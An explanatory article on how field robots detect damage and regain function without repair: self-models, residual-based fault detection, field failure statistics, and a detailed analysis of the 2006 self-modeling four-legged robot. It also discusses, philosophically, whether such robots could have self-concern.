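# Self-modeling and damage recovery in field robots

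## What damage recovery, self-models and self-concern mean

In robotics, damage recovery means regaining useful function after damage by changing how the robot moves, without repairing its body. It matters most for field robots, which work outside controlled factories and laboratories (on other planets or inside nuclear plants, for example), where repair is slow, costly or impossible. Several recovery methods depend on a self-model, the robot's internal model of its own body, which predicts what its movements will do. Having a self-model in this engineering sense does not settle whether a robot is aware or can have a stake in its own survival.

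Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, damaged a six-legged robot in several ways. Before the damage, it walked at 0.24 meters per second with a standard hand-designed gait, or repeating pattern of leg movements. With one leg shortened by half, the same gait moved it at about 0.04 meters per second. The robot's software then tried other gaits on the damaged body and chose one that restored the speed to 0.24 meters per second (the median over 40 runs). Across the four kinds of leg damage in the experiment, this typically took about a minute and eight trials. A new movement that works despite damage, such as a limp, is called a compensatory behavior. The recovery was complete only relative to the hand-designed gait, since the same software found gaits that reached 0.32 meters per second on the intact robot.

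The robot has 18 motors, three per leg, and each motor turns a joint. Most robots have some sensors that measure their own bodies, such as the angle of a joint or the tilt of the trunk. Roboticists call this proprioception. Other sensors, such as cameras, measure the robot's surroundings. This robot estimates its walking speed with a depth camera, which measures the distance to surrounding surfaces. A program called the controller, or policy, turns sensor readings into motor commands.

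Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, describe a typical arrangement for a four-legged robot weighing 68 kg. Fifty times a second, their controller issues a target angle for every joint. A simpler rule then converts each target into a torque, the turning force that the motor should apply:

$$\tau = K_p\,(q_{\text{target}} - q) - K_d\,\dot{q}$$

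Here $q$ is the joint's present angle and $\dot{q}$ is how fast that angle is changing. The constant $K_p$ sets how hard the motor pulls toward the target, and $K_d$ sets how strongly it brakes. Damage can break this chain at several points. A motor without power applies no torque, whatever the formula gives, so the joint swings freely under the robot's weight. A jammed gear holds the joint at one angle. If a leg snaps below its last joint, the motors can still apply the torques the formula gives, but the leg no longer reaches the ground where the controller's designers assumed it would.

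Most work on damage recovery also relies on a simulator, a program that calculates how a body of a given shape and weight would move under given motor commands. A simulator can run millions of movements without wearing out the robot, but its predictions can be badly wrong. In *Robot Metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024) built a triangular crawling robot that covered 0.34 body lengths per movement cycle in simulation and 0.06 on real carpet. They attributed the gap mostly to friction and surface texture.

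### Detecting a fault, diagnosing it and switching plans

The traditional way to handle damage begins with fault detection. Software compares a sensor reading with the value a model of the healthy robot predicted. The difference is called a residual, and a large one signals that the body no longer behaves as expected. The next step is diagnosis, which identifies which part has failed and how. Finally, the robot switches to a plan that engineers prepared for that failure.

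Control engineers call this sequence active fault-tolerant control. *Fault-Tolerant Control Design in Scrubber Plant with Fault on Sensor Sensitivity* (2023) contrasts it with passive fault-tolerant control, in which a single fixed controller tolerates a set of faults known beforehand and needs no diagnosis. Researchers still use the active approach on legged robots. In *Learning-Based Fault Detection for Legged Robots in Remote Dynamic Environments*, Stewart-Height, Jahagirdar and Matni (2026) train a detector to recognize a fault in one limb of a four-legged robot from its internal sensors, so that the controller can select a suitable three-legged gait. This design is sensible when engineers have anticipated the fault, because they can test the substitute gait before the robot leaves the workshop.

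Listing every possible damage condition in advance is impractical. If each of the robot's 18 joints could only be sound, locked or limp, there would already be 3<sup>18</sup>, or roughly 387 million, possible conditions, without counting bent parts and shortened legs. Many of those would leave the robot unable to recover, and one plan can work for many of the rest, but nobody can check them all. Real damage also doesn't always fit these categories. In a second experiment, on a robotic arm, Cully and colleagues gave one joint a permanent 45-degree offset. Such a joint still moves on command but always ends up in the wrong place, so a diagnostic program that distinguishes only sound, locked and limp joints cannot diagnose it correctly.

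Cully and colleagues write that the sequence can fail because the diagnosis is wrong, or because nobody supplied a plan for the damage that was correctly diagnosed. They add that the sensors needed for self-monitoring are expensive. More sensors would help only with wrong diagnoses.

### Four ways to keep working

*Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues, 2026) divides most research on adapting to damage into two families. In self-modeling, the robot's software models how the damaged body moves and uses that model to plan. In what the paper calls control-adaptation, the software searches for effective behavior without first modeling the body. Control-adaptation includes two different procedures, searching after the damage and training before it. If these are counted separately, physical repair is a fourth option.

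To revise a robot's self-model after damage, the software moves the body, compares the sensor readings with the model's predictions, and alters the model until the two roughly agree. It can then use the model to search for a new gait before the robot tries to walk. Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006), in *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling*, did this with a four-legged robot that lost the lower part of a leg. Before the damage occurs, the robot needs suitable sensors and a type of model that can represent the damage it might suffer. The second requirement is easy to underrate. *Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots* (2025) computes new gaits for a six-legged robot with whole legs missing, but leaves partly damaged legs to future work.

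After damage, self-modeling usually needs exploratory movements and computing time. *Zero-Shot Adaptation to Robot Structural Damage via Natural Language-Informed Kinodynamics Modeling* (2026) avoids the movements by adjusting a vehicle's motion model from a description of the damage in words, but whoever supplies the description must then diagnose the damage. The advantage of self-modeling is that an accurate model can serve tasks other than walking. How much data it needs is less clear, since Avtges and colleagues call it relatively data-efficient and, shortly afterwards, "sample intensive".

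A damaged robot can recover by **searching for a behavior that works**, as in the shortened-leg case. Before deployment, a simulator produced a behavior-performance map, a library of about 13,000 gaits, each the best found for its type. Building one map took roughly two weeks on one computer. After the damage, the robot needs a way to measure its own performance and enough room to try a few gaits, but neither the robot nor its operators have to find out what broke.

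The drawback is that every trial happens on a damaged machine. Bongard told Scientific American, in *Resilient Robot Hobbles Along, Even if Injured*, that a planetary rover cannot go through hundreds of thousands of trials because it may damage itself further or fall off a cliff. Eight trials are much less risky, but still a risk on a slope. Kim (2026), in *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, simulates the harder reset-free case, in which each trial begins wherever the last one left the robot. The search found better gaits than the comparison methods, but the robot still walked poorly after losing a whole leg or its lower segment.

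**Running a controller that adapts by itself.** Nearly all the work in this approach comes before the damage. In reinforcement learning, a training program adjusts a controller over many simulated attempts to raise a numerical score, the reward. If the simulated bodies vary enough, the finished controller can respond to a changed body from its recent sensor readings alone, without a separate diagnosis or a pause to search a library. In *LocoFormer*, a paper from the company Skild AI, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained one controller on about 100,000 computer-generated robots. They then cut off the lower legs of a real four-legged robot, a change that the training had not included. The robot stepped in place at first and began to walk after 7 to 8 seconds according to the main text, or "tens of seconds" according to a figure caption.

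Before any damage occurs, this approach requires a large amount of computing and a range of simulated bodies broad enough to prepare the controller for the real damage. Engineers cannot easily tell in advance which damage falls outside that range. Once damaged, the robot needs only working sensors and a few seconds in which a stumble does no further harm.

**Repairing the material body.** Repair is the option that most resembles healing, though it is not damage recovery in the strict sense. Wyder and colleagues assembled robots from bar-shaped modules joined by magnets. A module contracts and detaches when its battery runs low. In one experiment, a robot shed its depleted module and picked up a replacement nearby. A human operator controlled the whole procedure from a keyboard, and the pickup required a sloping floor. Other repairs happen within the material. In *VSL-Skin* (2026), fractured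 metal struts in a flexible robot skin regained their function after one heating cycle.

Repair requires a body with replaceable or mendable parts, and spares or energy within reach after damage. It may also require adaptive software. Avtges and colleagues cut and melted the soft actuators of a robotic wrist and glued some of them back together. Glue changes how the material bends, so their software treats a repair as a change to the body, just as it treats a cut.

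These approaches overlap. The trained controller in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) also estimates physical properties of its own body as the robot walks. When the experimenters restricted the joints of the front right leg, the robot kept that leg on the ground as a crutch and swung the left one forward. Such estimates are only part of a self-model, because they do not by themselves predict what a movement will do. A controller can still use them to adapt in ways nobody planned, such as the crutch.

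### Three senses of "self"

A self-model is a model of the machine that uses it. The mathematics doesn't require the machine to be aware that the model describes it. The calculation doesn't even have to take place inside the robot. Bongard suggested to Scientific American that the 2006 robot could communicate wirelessly with a bank of computers to speed up the modeling. A model computed that way would be just as accurate, and just as useful for finding a limping gait.

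Calling a robot self-aware claims more than saying it has a self-model. At a minimum, self-awareness means that a system represents the body it models as its own, and many people use the term for something stronger, an experience of being oneself. Reports on robots easily move from describing a body model to claiming this experience. The Engineer's *The conscious robot*, for example, describes a machine that could detect its own shape and use the information to adapt to damage. The machine has a self-model, but detecting its shape doesn't settle whether it is conscious.

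A system has self-concern if its own continued existence matters to it, so that events are good or bad for the system itself and not only for its user. In principle, self-concern can occur separately from damage recovery and self-models. A machine could have an accurate model of its body without having a stake in anything. On some views, a bacterium has a stake in staying alive, although it has no model of its shape and no awareness of itself.

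The field's vocabulary makes it easy to read self-concern into robots. Stewart-Height and colleagues write that detecting and adjusting to limb damage is the difference between survival and death for humans and animals, and also for robots on remote assignments. Kim gives each gait a "survival" score, the share of twelve short segments in which the simulated robot stays stable at least 80 percent of the time and has its torso on the ground no more than 20 percent of the time. Liu and colleagues include a constant bonus labeled "alive" in the reward used to train their controller. The score is a measurement and the bonus is a training signal, and people chose both because they wanted robots that stay upright. Peter Weiss likewise reported in Science News that the 2006 robot picked the movements it predicted would carry it farthest, and that its designers had specified distance as the quantity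 to maximize.

Biological views of consciousness hold that experience depends on features of living things, such as metabolism or the regulation of a body that can die. On several of these views, the important feature is that a living thing must keep itself going or cease to exist. A robot that loses a leg, finds a way to limp and carries on behaves in some ways like an injured animal. Is the likeness only behavioral, so that only the people who built and sent the robot have something to lose, or could the robot itself have something to lose? And if customers keep paying for machines that work through damage, would that demand lead engineers toward self-concern, or only toward better ways of compensating for damage?

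## How robots fail in the field and how they notice it

How useful damage recovery is depends on what stops robots outside the laboratory. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) pooled 10 studies of unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs), covering 15 models in military or urban search-and-rescue use. One study came from the rescue effort at the World Trade Center, another followed 13 robots through two years of regular use, and the other eight were field tests at Fort Leonard Wood, a US Army base. On average, the robots worked for 6 to 20 hours between failures. The range is wide partly because the figure depends on what counts as a failure, as Carlson (2004) points out in *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field*.

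Even a mean time between failures of 20 hours is poor for a working machine. If failures arrive at a constant average rate, the chance of working for $t$ hours without one is $e^{-t/M}$, where $M$ is the mean time between failures. A robot therefore has a 26 percent chance of completing an eight-hour shift without a failure when $M$ is 6 hours, and a 67 percent chance when $M$ is 20 hours.

The studies differ on which parts fail most. In one, half of the failures were in the effectors, the parts that move the robot or act on its surroundings, such as tracks and arms. In another, 54 percent were in the control system. Carlson and Murphy also list short wireless range and too little bandwidth for video among the common causes, neither of which a robot can fix by changing its gait.

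Many failures could be repaired on the spot but still stopped the work. Carlson reports that about two-thirds of the failures in two of the sources were repairable in the field. In another source, 94 percent of failures suspended the robot's task until someone made the repair. *Mission Reliability Estimation for Repairable Robot Teams* (Stancliff, Dolan and Trebi-Ollenu, 2005) cites literature in which field robots were unavailable about half of the time. It contrasts them with NASA's planetary rovers, which were far more reliable and far more expensive, although wheels have failed on Mars too.

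### Newer records

Those robots are now more than 20 years old, and manufacturers publish little that allows a direct comparison. Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* gives a mean time between falls of "hundreds of hours" for Spot, the company's four-legged robot. A robot can fall and get up again, or stop working while standing, so this figure is not a failure rate. The company runs a test fleet for more than 2,000 hours a week, so at that rate its engineers should see several falls a week. ANYbotics' *Long-term Outdoor ANYmal Trials Ensures Reliable Autonomous Performance* describes a four-legged robot, ANYmal, that patrols a Zurich electricity substation year-round, but gives no failure rate.

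For *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025), Mattamala, Chebrolu and colleagues sent ANYmal robots on 16 missions in Finnish, Swiss and British forests, with a safety operator walking behind. Their table adds up to 67 interventions in about 2.8 hours, or one every two and a half minutes. Most interventions lasted a few seconds and were needed because the software could not find a path. One robot sank up to its body in a bog, and another tripped and fell in dense undergrowth while a person was steering it. The researchers trusted the rugged hardware enough not to worry about breaking it.

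*Mine Tunnel Exploration using Multiple Quadrupedal Robots* (2019) reports sensor failures in about half of the 10 to 15 missions run over four days in a research mine. Typically a laser scanner shut down, probably because of its power supply, or a tracking camera lost its position completely. Other missions ended when a robot fell on gravel, a slippery surface or a dip in the ground.

Better engineering prevents some hardware failures. Team CoSTAR competed in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US defense agency's contest in underground exploration. Cameras and enclosures broke on its early equipment, according to *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025), but the sensor and computer pack on its robots ran through the final without a hardware failure. Falls also do less damage than one might expect. *Berkeley Humanoid* (2024) reports that its two-legged robot fell 38 times with only two hardware failures,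 which it attributes to loose screws and glue.

These newer accounts of legged robots describe failed sensors, falls and trapped robots much more often than broken legs. This suggests that a limping gait would have saved fewer missions than one might expect. But the samples are small, and robots sent to more dangerous places will presumably break more often.

Underwater gliders, which sink and rise by changing their buoyancy and have few moving parts, last much longer. *Underwater glider reliability and implications for survey design* covers 205 deployments by 12 European laboratories between 2008 and 2012. A deep-water glider had about a 50 percent chance of completing a 90-day mission, and a shallow-water glider had a 59 percent chance of completing 30 days. If the failure rate is constant, deep-water missions end early about once per 130 days of operation on average.

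*Failure Modes and Reliability Analysis of Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) reports 63 aborts from 19 kinds of failure in what are apparently the same 205 missions. Loss of power was the second most common kind. The paper also cites studies that attribute more than half of all lost underwater vehicles to power failures, and a robot without power can't compute a new way to swim.

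The failure rate alone is a poor guide to how much disruption failures cause. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), 96 robots did handling tasks such as packaging phones, with operators on hand. A fault occurred in the fleet every 22 minutes, or roughly once per 35 hours for each robot, yet faults took up only 1.3 percent of total robot time. By contrast, Redwing, an underwater glider, set out in October 2025 to circle the globe, but a crew had to retrieve it in May 2026 after it suffered unexpected damage (Ocean News, *Redwing Takes a Pause in Global Autonomous Journey for Repairs*).

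### From a residual to an alarm

An operator who can see the robot will often notice a fault first. But the radio link may be too weak for video underground, and an enemy may jam it in combat, as *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026) notes. The robot's own software then has to detect the fault.

It does so with the residual, which at moment $t$ is the actual reading $y_t$ minus $\hat{y}_t$, the value predicted from recent readings and motor commands:

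$$r_t = y_t - \hat{y}_t$$

The residual is rarely zero even on a healthy robot, because sensors are noisy and models are imperfect. Engineers therefore measure its standard deviation $\sigma$ and set a threshold at a multiple of $\sigma$, often $3\sigma$. A single reading may exceed the threshold by chance, so the software raises an alarm only if the residual stays above it for several readings in a row.

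Suppose a sensor measures a knee's angle 100 times a second, and the healthy residual has a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. The threshold is then 1.5 degrees, and the software waits for five crossings in a row. The knee motor loses power while the leg is carrying weight, and the joint starts to fold. Leaving out the noise, the residual might grow like this:

| Time since power loss (ms) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
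|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of residual (degrees) | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 7.0 | 9.2 |
| Crossings in a row | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The alarm comes after 80 milliseconds, 40 milliseconds later than it would without the waiting rule. By then the knee is about 9 degrees from where it should be.

The delay buys a huge reduction in false alarms, at least on paper. If the noise follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, a healthy residual falls outside three standard deviations 0.27 percent of the time. At 100 readings a second, that means a false alarm about every 4 seconds from one sensor. A robot with 18 such sensors, one per joint, would raise about five every second. Requiring five crossings in a row changes the probability to

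$$0.0027^5 \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-13}$$

or about 1.4 in 10 trillion. One sensor would then give a false alarm roughly once in 2,200 years.

This calculation multiplies the five probabilities together, which is valid only if each error is independent of the one before. On a slope, the errors share a cause. The downhill legs carry more of the robot's weight, so if the model assumes level ground, their knees will bend slightly more than predicted at every reading. If the slope adds a steady 1 degree to the residual, the noise has to add only half a degree to cross the threshold, which happens about 16 percent of the time. The probability of five crossings in a row is then about 1 in 10,000, and false alarms come about every two minutes. If the slope adds 1.5 degrees, half of all readings cross the threshold, and the first false alarm comes after about 0.6 seconds on average.

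Mud breaks the assumption in a different way. It grips a foot as the leg lifts and then lets go, and a tug lasting a fifth of a second affects 20 successive readings. If the reading after a crossing has a 90 percent chance of crossing as well, the probability of five crossings in a row is $0.0027 \times 0.9^4$, or about 0.0018, which is more than ten billion times the probability for independent errors.

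Engineers can correct for some of this. A tilt sensor measures the slope so that the model can include it. Engineers can also make the waiting time longer than mud pulls on a leg in most cases, but a leg that has really lost power may have collapsed by then.

### A learned detector for missing legs

The method above needs a model that predicts each reading, and an accurate one may not be available. Stewart-Height and colleagues instead train a neural network on recordings of the healthy robot. Their data come from 170 trials in which a four-legged robot pronked (bounced along with its legs pushing off together) for one or two meters. The robot was intact in 70 trials and missing one leg in the other 100. For each leg, the robot recorded position, velocity and the electric current in two hip motors, 60 times a second.

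The network is an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. Here it squeezes the four measurements down to two numbers and expands them back to four. During training on intact trials only, it gets better at reconstructing patterns that occur in healthy movement. Readings from a damaged robot follow other patterns, so the reconstruction should be worse. The average squared difference between the input and the reconstruction plays the role of the residual, and the software flags a sample when this error exceeds

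$$\text{threshold} = \mu + x\,\sigma$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the error on the training data. The researchers chose $x$ by trying different values, and they deliberately favored catching damage over avoiding false alarms.

The paper reports results for the two front legs, each with its own model. With the left front leg missing, the detector flagged 99.89 percent of the damaged samples and passed 84.39 percent of the healthy ones. For the right front leg, the figures were 96.86 and 82.48 percent. The detector missed very little damage, but it flagged about one healthy sample in six. If each sample is a single reading, a healthy robot would trigger nine or ten false alarms a second. The paper doesn't describe a rule for waiting for several flags before raising an alarm. Requiring five in a row would still leave a false alarm every two to four minutes,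 even if the errors were independent.

The damaged robot was performing a three-legged version of the gait, so the detector may partly be responding to the change of gait and not the missing leg. In the field, a robot that has just lost a leg will still be running its four-legged gait. The analysis also took place offline, after the trials, and the paper includes no tests on mud or slopes. Healthy data alone was enough to separate these two sets of recordings, which is useful because nobody has to break a robot to train the detector, but the paper doesn't yet show that a walking robot could rely on the result.

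Other learned detectors work while the robot moves. *FT-WBC* (2026) presents a controller for a legged robot with an arm, including a module that estimates which motor is impaired. In one example, the module settled on the correct joint about 0.05 seconds after the researchers introduced the fault, and it ignored brief oscillations in the noisy readings. But the module outputs only a joint number, so it cannot report a leg bent between two joints.

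### Telling the body from the ground

A more basic difficulty affects hand-built and learned detectors alike. The residual combines everything that the model left out:

$$r_t = b_t + g_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $b_t$ is the effect of a change in the body, $g_t$ is the effect of a change in the ground, and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise. The software has access only to their sum.

If a robot's leg extends 3 centimeters farther than predicted before the foot takes any weight, the lower leg may have snapped, leaving it 3 centimeters shorter. Or the ground may be 3 centimeters lower than the model assumed, or soft enough for the foot to sink that far. A worn gear can look similar, because the motor has to turn through the slack before the leg pushes back, and a sensor on the motor's side of the gear registers this as extra movement. All of these can produce the same residual (the difference between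 predicted and measured movement) on a single step.

Some robots use such readings to learn about the ground. In *Load-bearing Assessment for Safe Locomotion of Quadruped Robots on Collapsing Terrain* (2025), a four-legged robot presses on the ground with a foot before putting its weight there. If the foot moves more than 3 centimeters, the software classifies the ground as collapsing and lifts the leg. If a joint gave way by the same amount, the software could wrongly classify the ground as collapsing.

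The 12 kg robot in *Effect of Gait Design on Proprioceptive Sensing of Terrain Properties* (2025) uses motor torque to measure sand and an artificial crust at each step. This works because the motors' low gear ratio makes forces at the foot show up clearly in the motor readings. The low gear ratio also makes a healthy leg's torque vary with the ground, which complicates detecting faults from the same signal.

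A longer history of readings helps distinguish damage from bad ground, because damage stays with the robot as it moves. If the same leg gives the same residual on gravel, grass and concrete, the leg is probably at fault. If a hind foot lands where the front foot did and gives the same residual, the ground is more likely the cause. Neither comparison helps much in a wide field of mud, where every step is on bad ground. In some cases, the robot could tell whether the leg is damaged by comparing a camera image of it with a learned model of the body's shape.

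Gravina and colleagues train their controller to infer which joint has lost power from a history of body-sensor readings, and they examine how the length of that history affects the inference. They simulate power loss on uneven terrain, so the controller gets some practice at telling the effects of the two apart. They tested the real robot on flat ground, where the effects of terrain are unlikely to be mistaken for a fault.

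### What a wrong decision costs

Because the two causes overlap, any threshold will produce some missed faults and some false alarms. After a missed fault, the robot keeps using movements that no longer suit its body. The six-legged robot with a shortened leg, for example, slowed to a sixth of its speed when using its standard gait. A robot may also lean on a leg that cannot hold it. The controller in *FT-WBC* uses its fault estimate to prevent this, reducing the weight on the faulty leg and the robot's tilt toward it as the arm reaches out.

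A false alarm can make a healthy four-legged robot switch to three legs, which is slower and less stable. How much that matters depends on how common faults are. Take the detector for the left front leg, and suppose that 1 percent of its samples come from a damaged robot. It would flag nearly all of those, but also 15.6 percent of the healthy samples, which are far more numerous. Only about 6 percent of its alarms would be real. If $p$ is the probability that an alarm is real, acting on it is worthwhile when

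$$p \times C_{\text{miss}} > (1-p) \times C_{\text{false}}$$

where the two $C$ terms are the costs of a missed fault and of a false alarm. With $p$ at 6 percent, a missed fault has to cost more than about 15 times as much as a false alarm. That may well be true of a robot on a cliff path, and it is unlikely to be true of one in a corridor with a technician next door.

The consequences also depend on how the robot responds to the alarm. *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments* (2021) describes a tracked robot whose motor controllers reset because of an overload while it was climbing stairs. As programmed, the robot restarted its software and then its hardware. Without working motor controllers, the flippers that held it on the stairs went slack, and it tumbled down. On level ground, the same restart would only have stopped the robot.

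The underwater vehicle Autosub-2 may have been lost in a similar way in 2005. According to Chen and colleagues, investigators thought a hardware fault had interrupted its power and led its navigation software to try to bring it up early. Surfacing is a sensible response to a fault in open water, but Autosub-2 was under Antarctic ice, and its operators never recovered it.

If an alarm is doubtful, a robot can make a test movement before it changes its gait. When it lifts the suspect leg and swings it in the air, the ground can't contribute to the residual, so any large residual that remains must come from the body or from an error in the model. The robot has to balance on its other legs during the test, which is easy on a level floor but risky on stairs.

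## Working out the body by experiment: the four-legged robot of 2006

A robot can experiment on its own body by lifting a possibly damaged leg and swinging it in the air. Bongard, Zykov and Lipson based a recovery method on such experiments. Their four-legged robot of 2006 started without a description of its shape. Its software inferred one from 16 short movements and used it to design a gait. When the robot later lost part of a leg, the software repeated the process.

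Sixteen movements was very few for the time. Robots that learned to move without a model of their bodies needed at least hundreds of trials, as Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006) note in a companion paper, and the usual alternative was a model an engineer had built by hand. *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (Koos, Cully and Mouret, 2013) lists two earlier robots that recovered from damage by trial and error. A snake-like robot took about 600 trials over 10 hours, and a four-legged robot with a broken leg took about 670 over 2 hours.

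### Inferring shape from tilt

The robot has a central body and four legs with two segments each. Eight motors drive its joints. Each joint has an angle sensor, and two more sensors measure how far the central body tilts. The software uses the angle sensors only to check that the joints reached the angles it commanded, so it infers the robot's shape entirely from tilt. This works because a long leg raises its corner of the body further than a short one when it pushes down, and a missing leg doesn't raise it at all. According to Bongard and Lipson (2014), in *Evolved Machines Shed Light on Robustness and Resilience*, the robot has no sensor that can detect the loss of a leg directly.

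Each candidate self-model is a small physical simulation of a body, with limbs of particular lengths joined in a particular arrangement. At the start, a great many arrangements are possible. "It could be a snake, it could be a tree," Lipson told the reporter Will Dunham. But the researchers had already specified that the body had eight limbs lying in one plane, and the physics was built into the simulator.

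### Choosing the next movement by disagreement

The robot first performs a random action, moving its eight motors to a set of target angles, which takes about five seconds. The software records the resulting tilt, then looks for 15 different bodies that would have tilted by about the same amount under the same commands.

It finds them with an evolutionary algorithm, which improves a population of candidates by selection and random change. The software simulates the action on each candidate body and deletes the candidates with the worst predictions. It copies the others with small random alterations, such as a longer limb or a limb attached in another place. In simplified form, the error of model $m$ after $k$ actions is

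$$E_m = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left|\,y_i - \hat{y}_m(a_i)\right|$$

where $y_i$ is the tilt that the sensors measured after action $a_i$, and $\hat{y}_m(a_i)$ is the tilt that model $m$ predicts for it. Each term is the size of a residual, which here counts against a candidate body instead of raising an alarm.

After one movement, very different bodies can fit the data equally well, and a second random movement may fail to separate them. The software therefore searches for the action whose predicted result differs most from one candidate to the next. Suppose that only three models remain and that the robot could perform either of two actions:

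| | Tilt predicted by model 1 | Tilt predicted by model 2 | Tilt predicted by model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 5° | 5° | 5° |
| Action B | 2° | 9° | 15° |

Action A is useless for choosing among the three models, because any result would count equally for or against all of them. At most, it could show that they are all wrong. The robot should run action B instead. If it then tilts by 8 degrees, the models' predictions are off by 6, 1 and 7 degrees, which makes model 2 by far the most accurate on this test.

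The variance of the predictions is a simple way to measure the disagreement among $n$ models:

$$D(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n}\left(\hat{y}_m(a) - \bar{y}(a)\right)^2$$

Here $\bar{y}(a)$ is the average prediction for action $a$. The variance is zero for action A and about 28 for action B. In the real procedure, a second evolutionary search simulates possible actions on all the candidate bodies and looks for one with high disagreement between the predictions. Bongard and Lipson say that someone watching from a distance would think the robot was moving at random.

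Machine-learning researchers call this idea query by committee. Its drawback for a robot in the field is that predictions also differ widely for movements near a tipping point, where a tiny difference between two models can change which way the simulated body falls. Such movements are hard to simulate accurately, and a robot beside a drop shouldn't try them at all. Disagreement measures only how informative a movement is likely to be, so engineers would have to add a penalty for danger.

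After the robot performs the chosen action, the software refits the candidates to all the readings so far and looks for another action. The cycle stops after 16 actions. A run required about 250,000 simulations, and Scientific American reported that the researchers set 20 minutes between movements. At that pace, a run with 80 seconds of movement takes about five hours.

### Designing a gait on the model

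The software then uses the most accurate model to search for a sequence of motor commands that moves the simulated body as far forward as possible. It tests every sequence in simulation, and the real robot performs only the best one.

The robot measured only tilt, but its models can also predict distance traveled because they are physical simulations, and a simulated body with the right limbs will move roughly as the real one does. Bongard and colleagues give this as a reason for not using a neural network, which would have learned to predict only tilt. Because the models represented the body explicitly, they could also see at a glance whether the software had got the shape right.

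The researchers tested this step by repeating the gait search 30 times on one model and running all 30 gaits on the undamaged robot, along with 30 random movement patterns for comparison. Unlike the random patterns, the designed gaits clearly tended to move the robot forward. According to Scientific American, one typical way the robot moved was by throwing its body forward, somewhat like an inchworm.

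The distances did not match the predictions exactly. Roboticists call this difference between simulated and real behavior the reality gap. Bongard and colleagues attribute it mostly to friction and to symmetrical postures from which the body can move in either direction. The model had the right general shape but predicted slipping poorly.

After damage, the software resumes the cycle from its best model so far. The damaged robot tilts in ways that model cannot account for, so candidate models with a shorter leg begin to fit the data better. The old gait then performs badly in the revised simulation, and the search replaces it, in this case with a hobble.

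### Results of the 180 runs

Bongard and colleagues compared their algorithm with two simpler versions. In baseline 1, the robot performed 16 random actions and the software fitted models to all the data afterwards. In baseline 2, the software alternated between acting and modeling, as in the full method, but picked each action at random. All three versions used the same number of movements and a similar amount of computing. The researchers ran each version 30 times before the damage and 30 times after it.

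| | Baseline 1: random actions, then modeling | Baseline 2: random actions alternating with modeling | Actions chosen by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before damage** | | | |
| Runs | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Physical actions per run | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Simulations per run | 262,080 ± 13,859 | 246,893 ± 17,469 | 262,024 ± 13,851 |
| Runs with the correct body plan | 7 | 8 | 13 |
| Success rate | 23.3% | 26.7% | 43.3% |
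| Mean model error (cm) | 9.62 ± 1.47 | 9.70 ± 1.45 | 7.31 ± 1.22 |
| **After damage** | | | |
| Runs | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Physical actions per run | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Simulations per run | 292,430 ± 44,375 | 278,140 ± 37,576 | 296,000 ± 22,351 |
| Mean error in the damaged leg's length (cm) | 5.60 ± 2.98 | 4.55 ± 3.22 | 2.17 ± 0.55 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations. A body plan counts as correct if the limbs connect in the right arrangement, whatever their lengths.

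The success counts are the weakest evidence in the table. The full method leads the baselines by 20 and 17 percentage points, but with 30 runs on each side, those leads are only 1.6 and 1.4 standard errors, and researchers usually look for about two. The full method also found the wrong body plan in 17 of its 30 runs, so a robot that ran it only once would more likely than not get its own body wrong.

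The error figures are much more convincing. Before damage, the full method's mean error was lower by more than six standard errors. After damage, its estimate of the shortened leg's length was off by 2.17 cm on average, about 22 percent of the true 9.7 cm, compared with 58 and 47 percent for the baselines. The full method was also off by a similar amount each time, while the baselines sometimes did well and sometimes very badly. This consistency matters because a damaged robot in the field may get only one attempt.

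Baseline 2 did no better than baseline 1 at finding the body plan, so the benefit comes from using the models to choose the next action, not from alternating between acting and modeling.

A robot cannot check its candidate models against its true shape, so it can only compare them with one another. Runs that ended in closer agreement among the candidates tended to be more accurate, but the rank correlation between final disagreement and actual error was moderate, at 0.425 across the 30 runs of the full method before damage. Candidates in one population often descend from the same few ancestors, so they may also agree because they share a mistake.

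### What the experiment left out

Bongard and colleagues used that correlation to pick the run whose models agreed most. They designed the gaits with the best model from that run and started every run after the damage, including the baselines, from the same model. They could make this selection without knowing the right answer, but it required 30 runs, which amounts to 480 physical actions, or about 160 hours with 20 minutes between movements. The post-damage results therefore describe a robot that already has a good model of its healthy body. This is a fair assumption for a factory-made machine, since its makers could supply the model from the design drawings.

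The software also had an easier problem after the damage, because it kept the arrangement of limbs it had already inferred and could change only their sizes. This suits a leg that has lost its lower segment, since the result is a shorter leg. But changing limb sizes cannot reproduce a joint with a permanent 45-degree offset, like the one in Cully and colleagues' robotic arm. The search would still return its closest match, a body with altered limb lengths that happened to tilt in a similar way.

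The test did not cover fault detection. According to the paper, the robot restarts the modeling when it detects unexpected sensor readings or receives an external signal. A person could therefore signal the damage, and the paper gives no figures for how soon the robot would have noticed it unaided. The paper also doesn't compare the robot's speed before and after the damage. It presents an example of a new gait and reports that the robot could continue moving forward, which is limited evidence of recovery.

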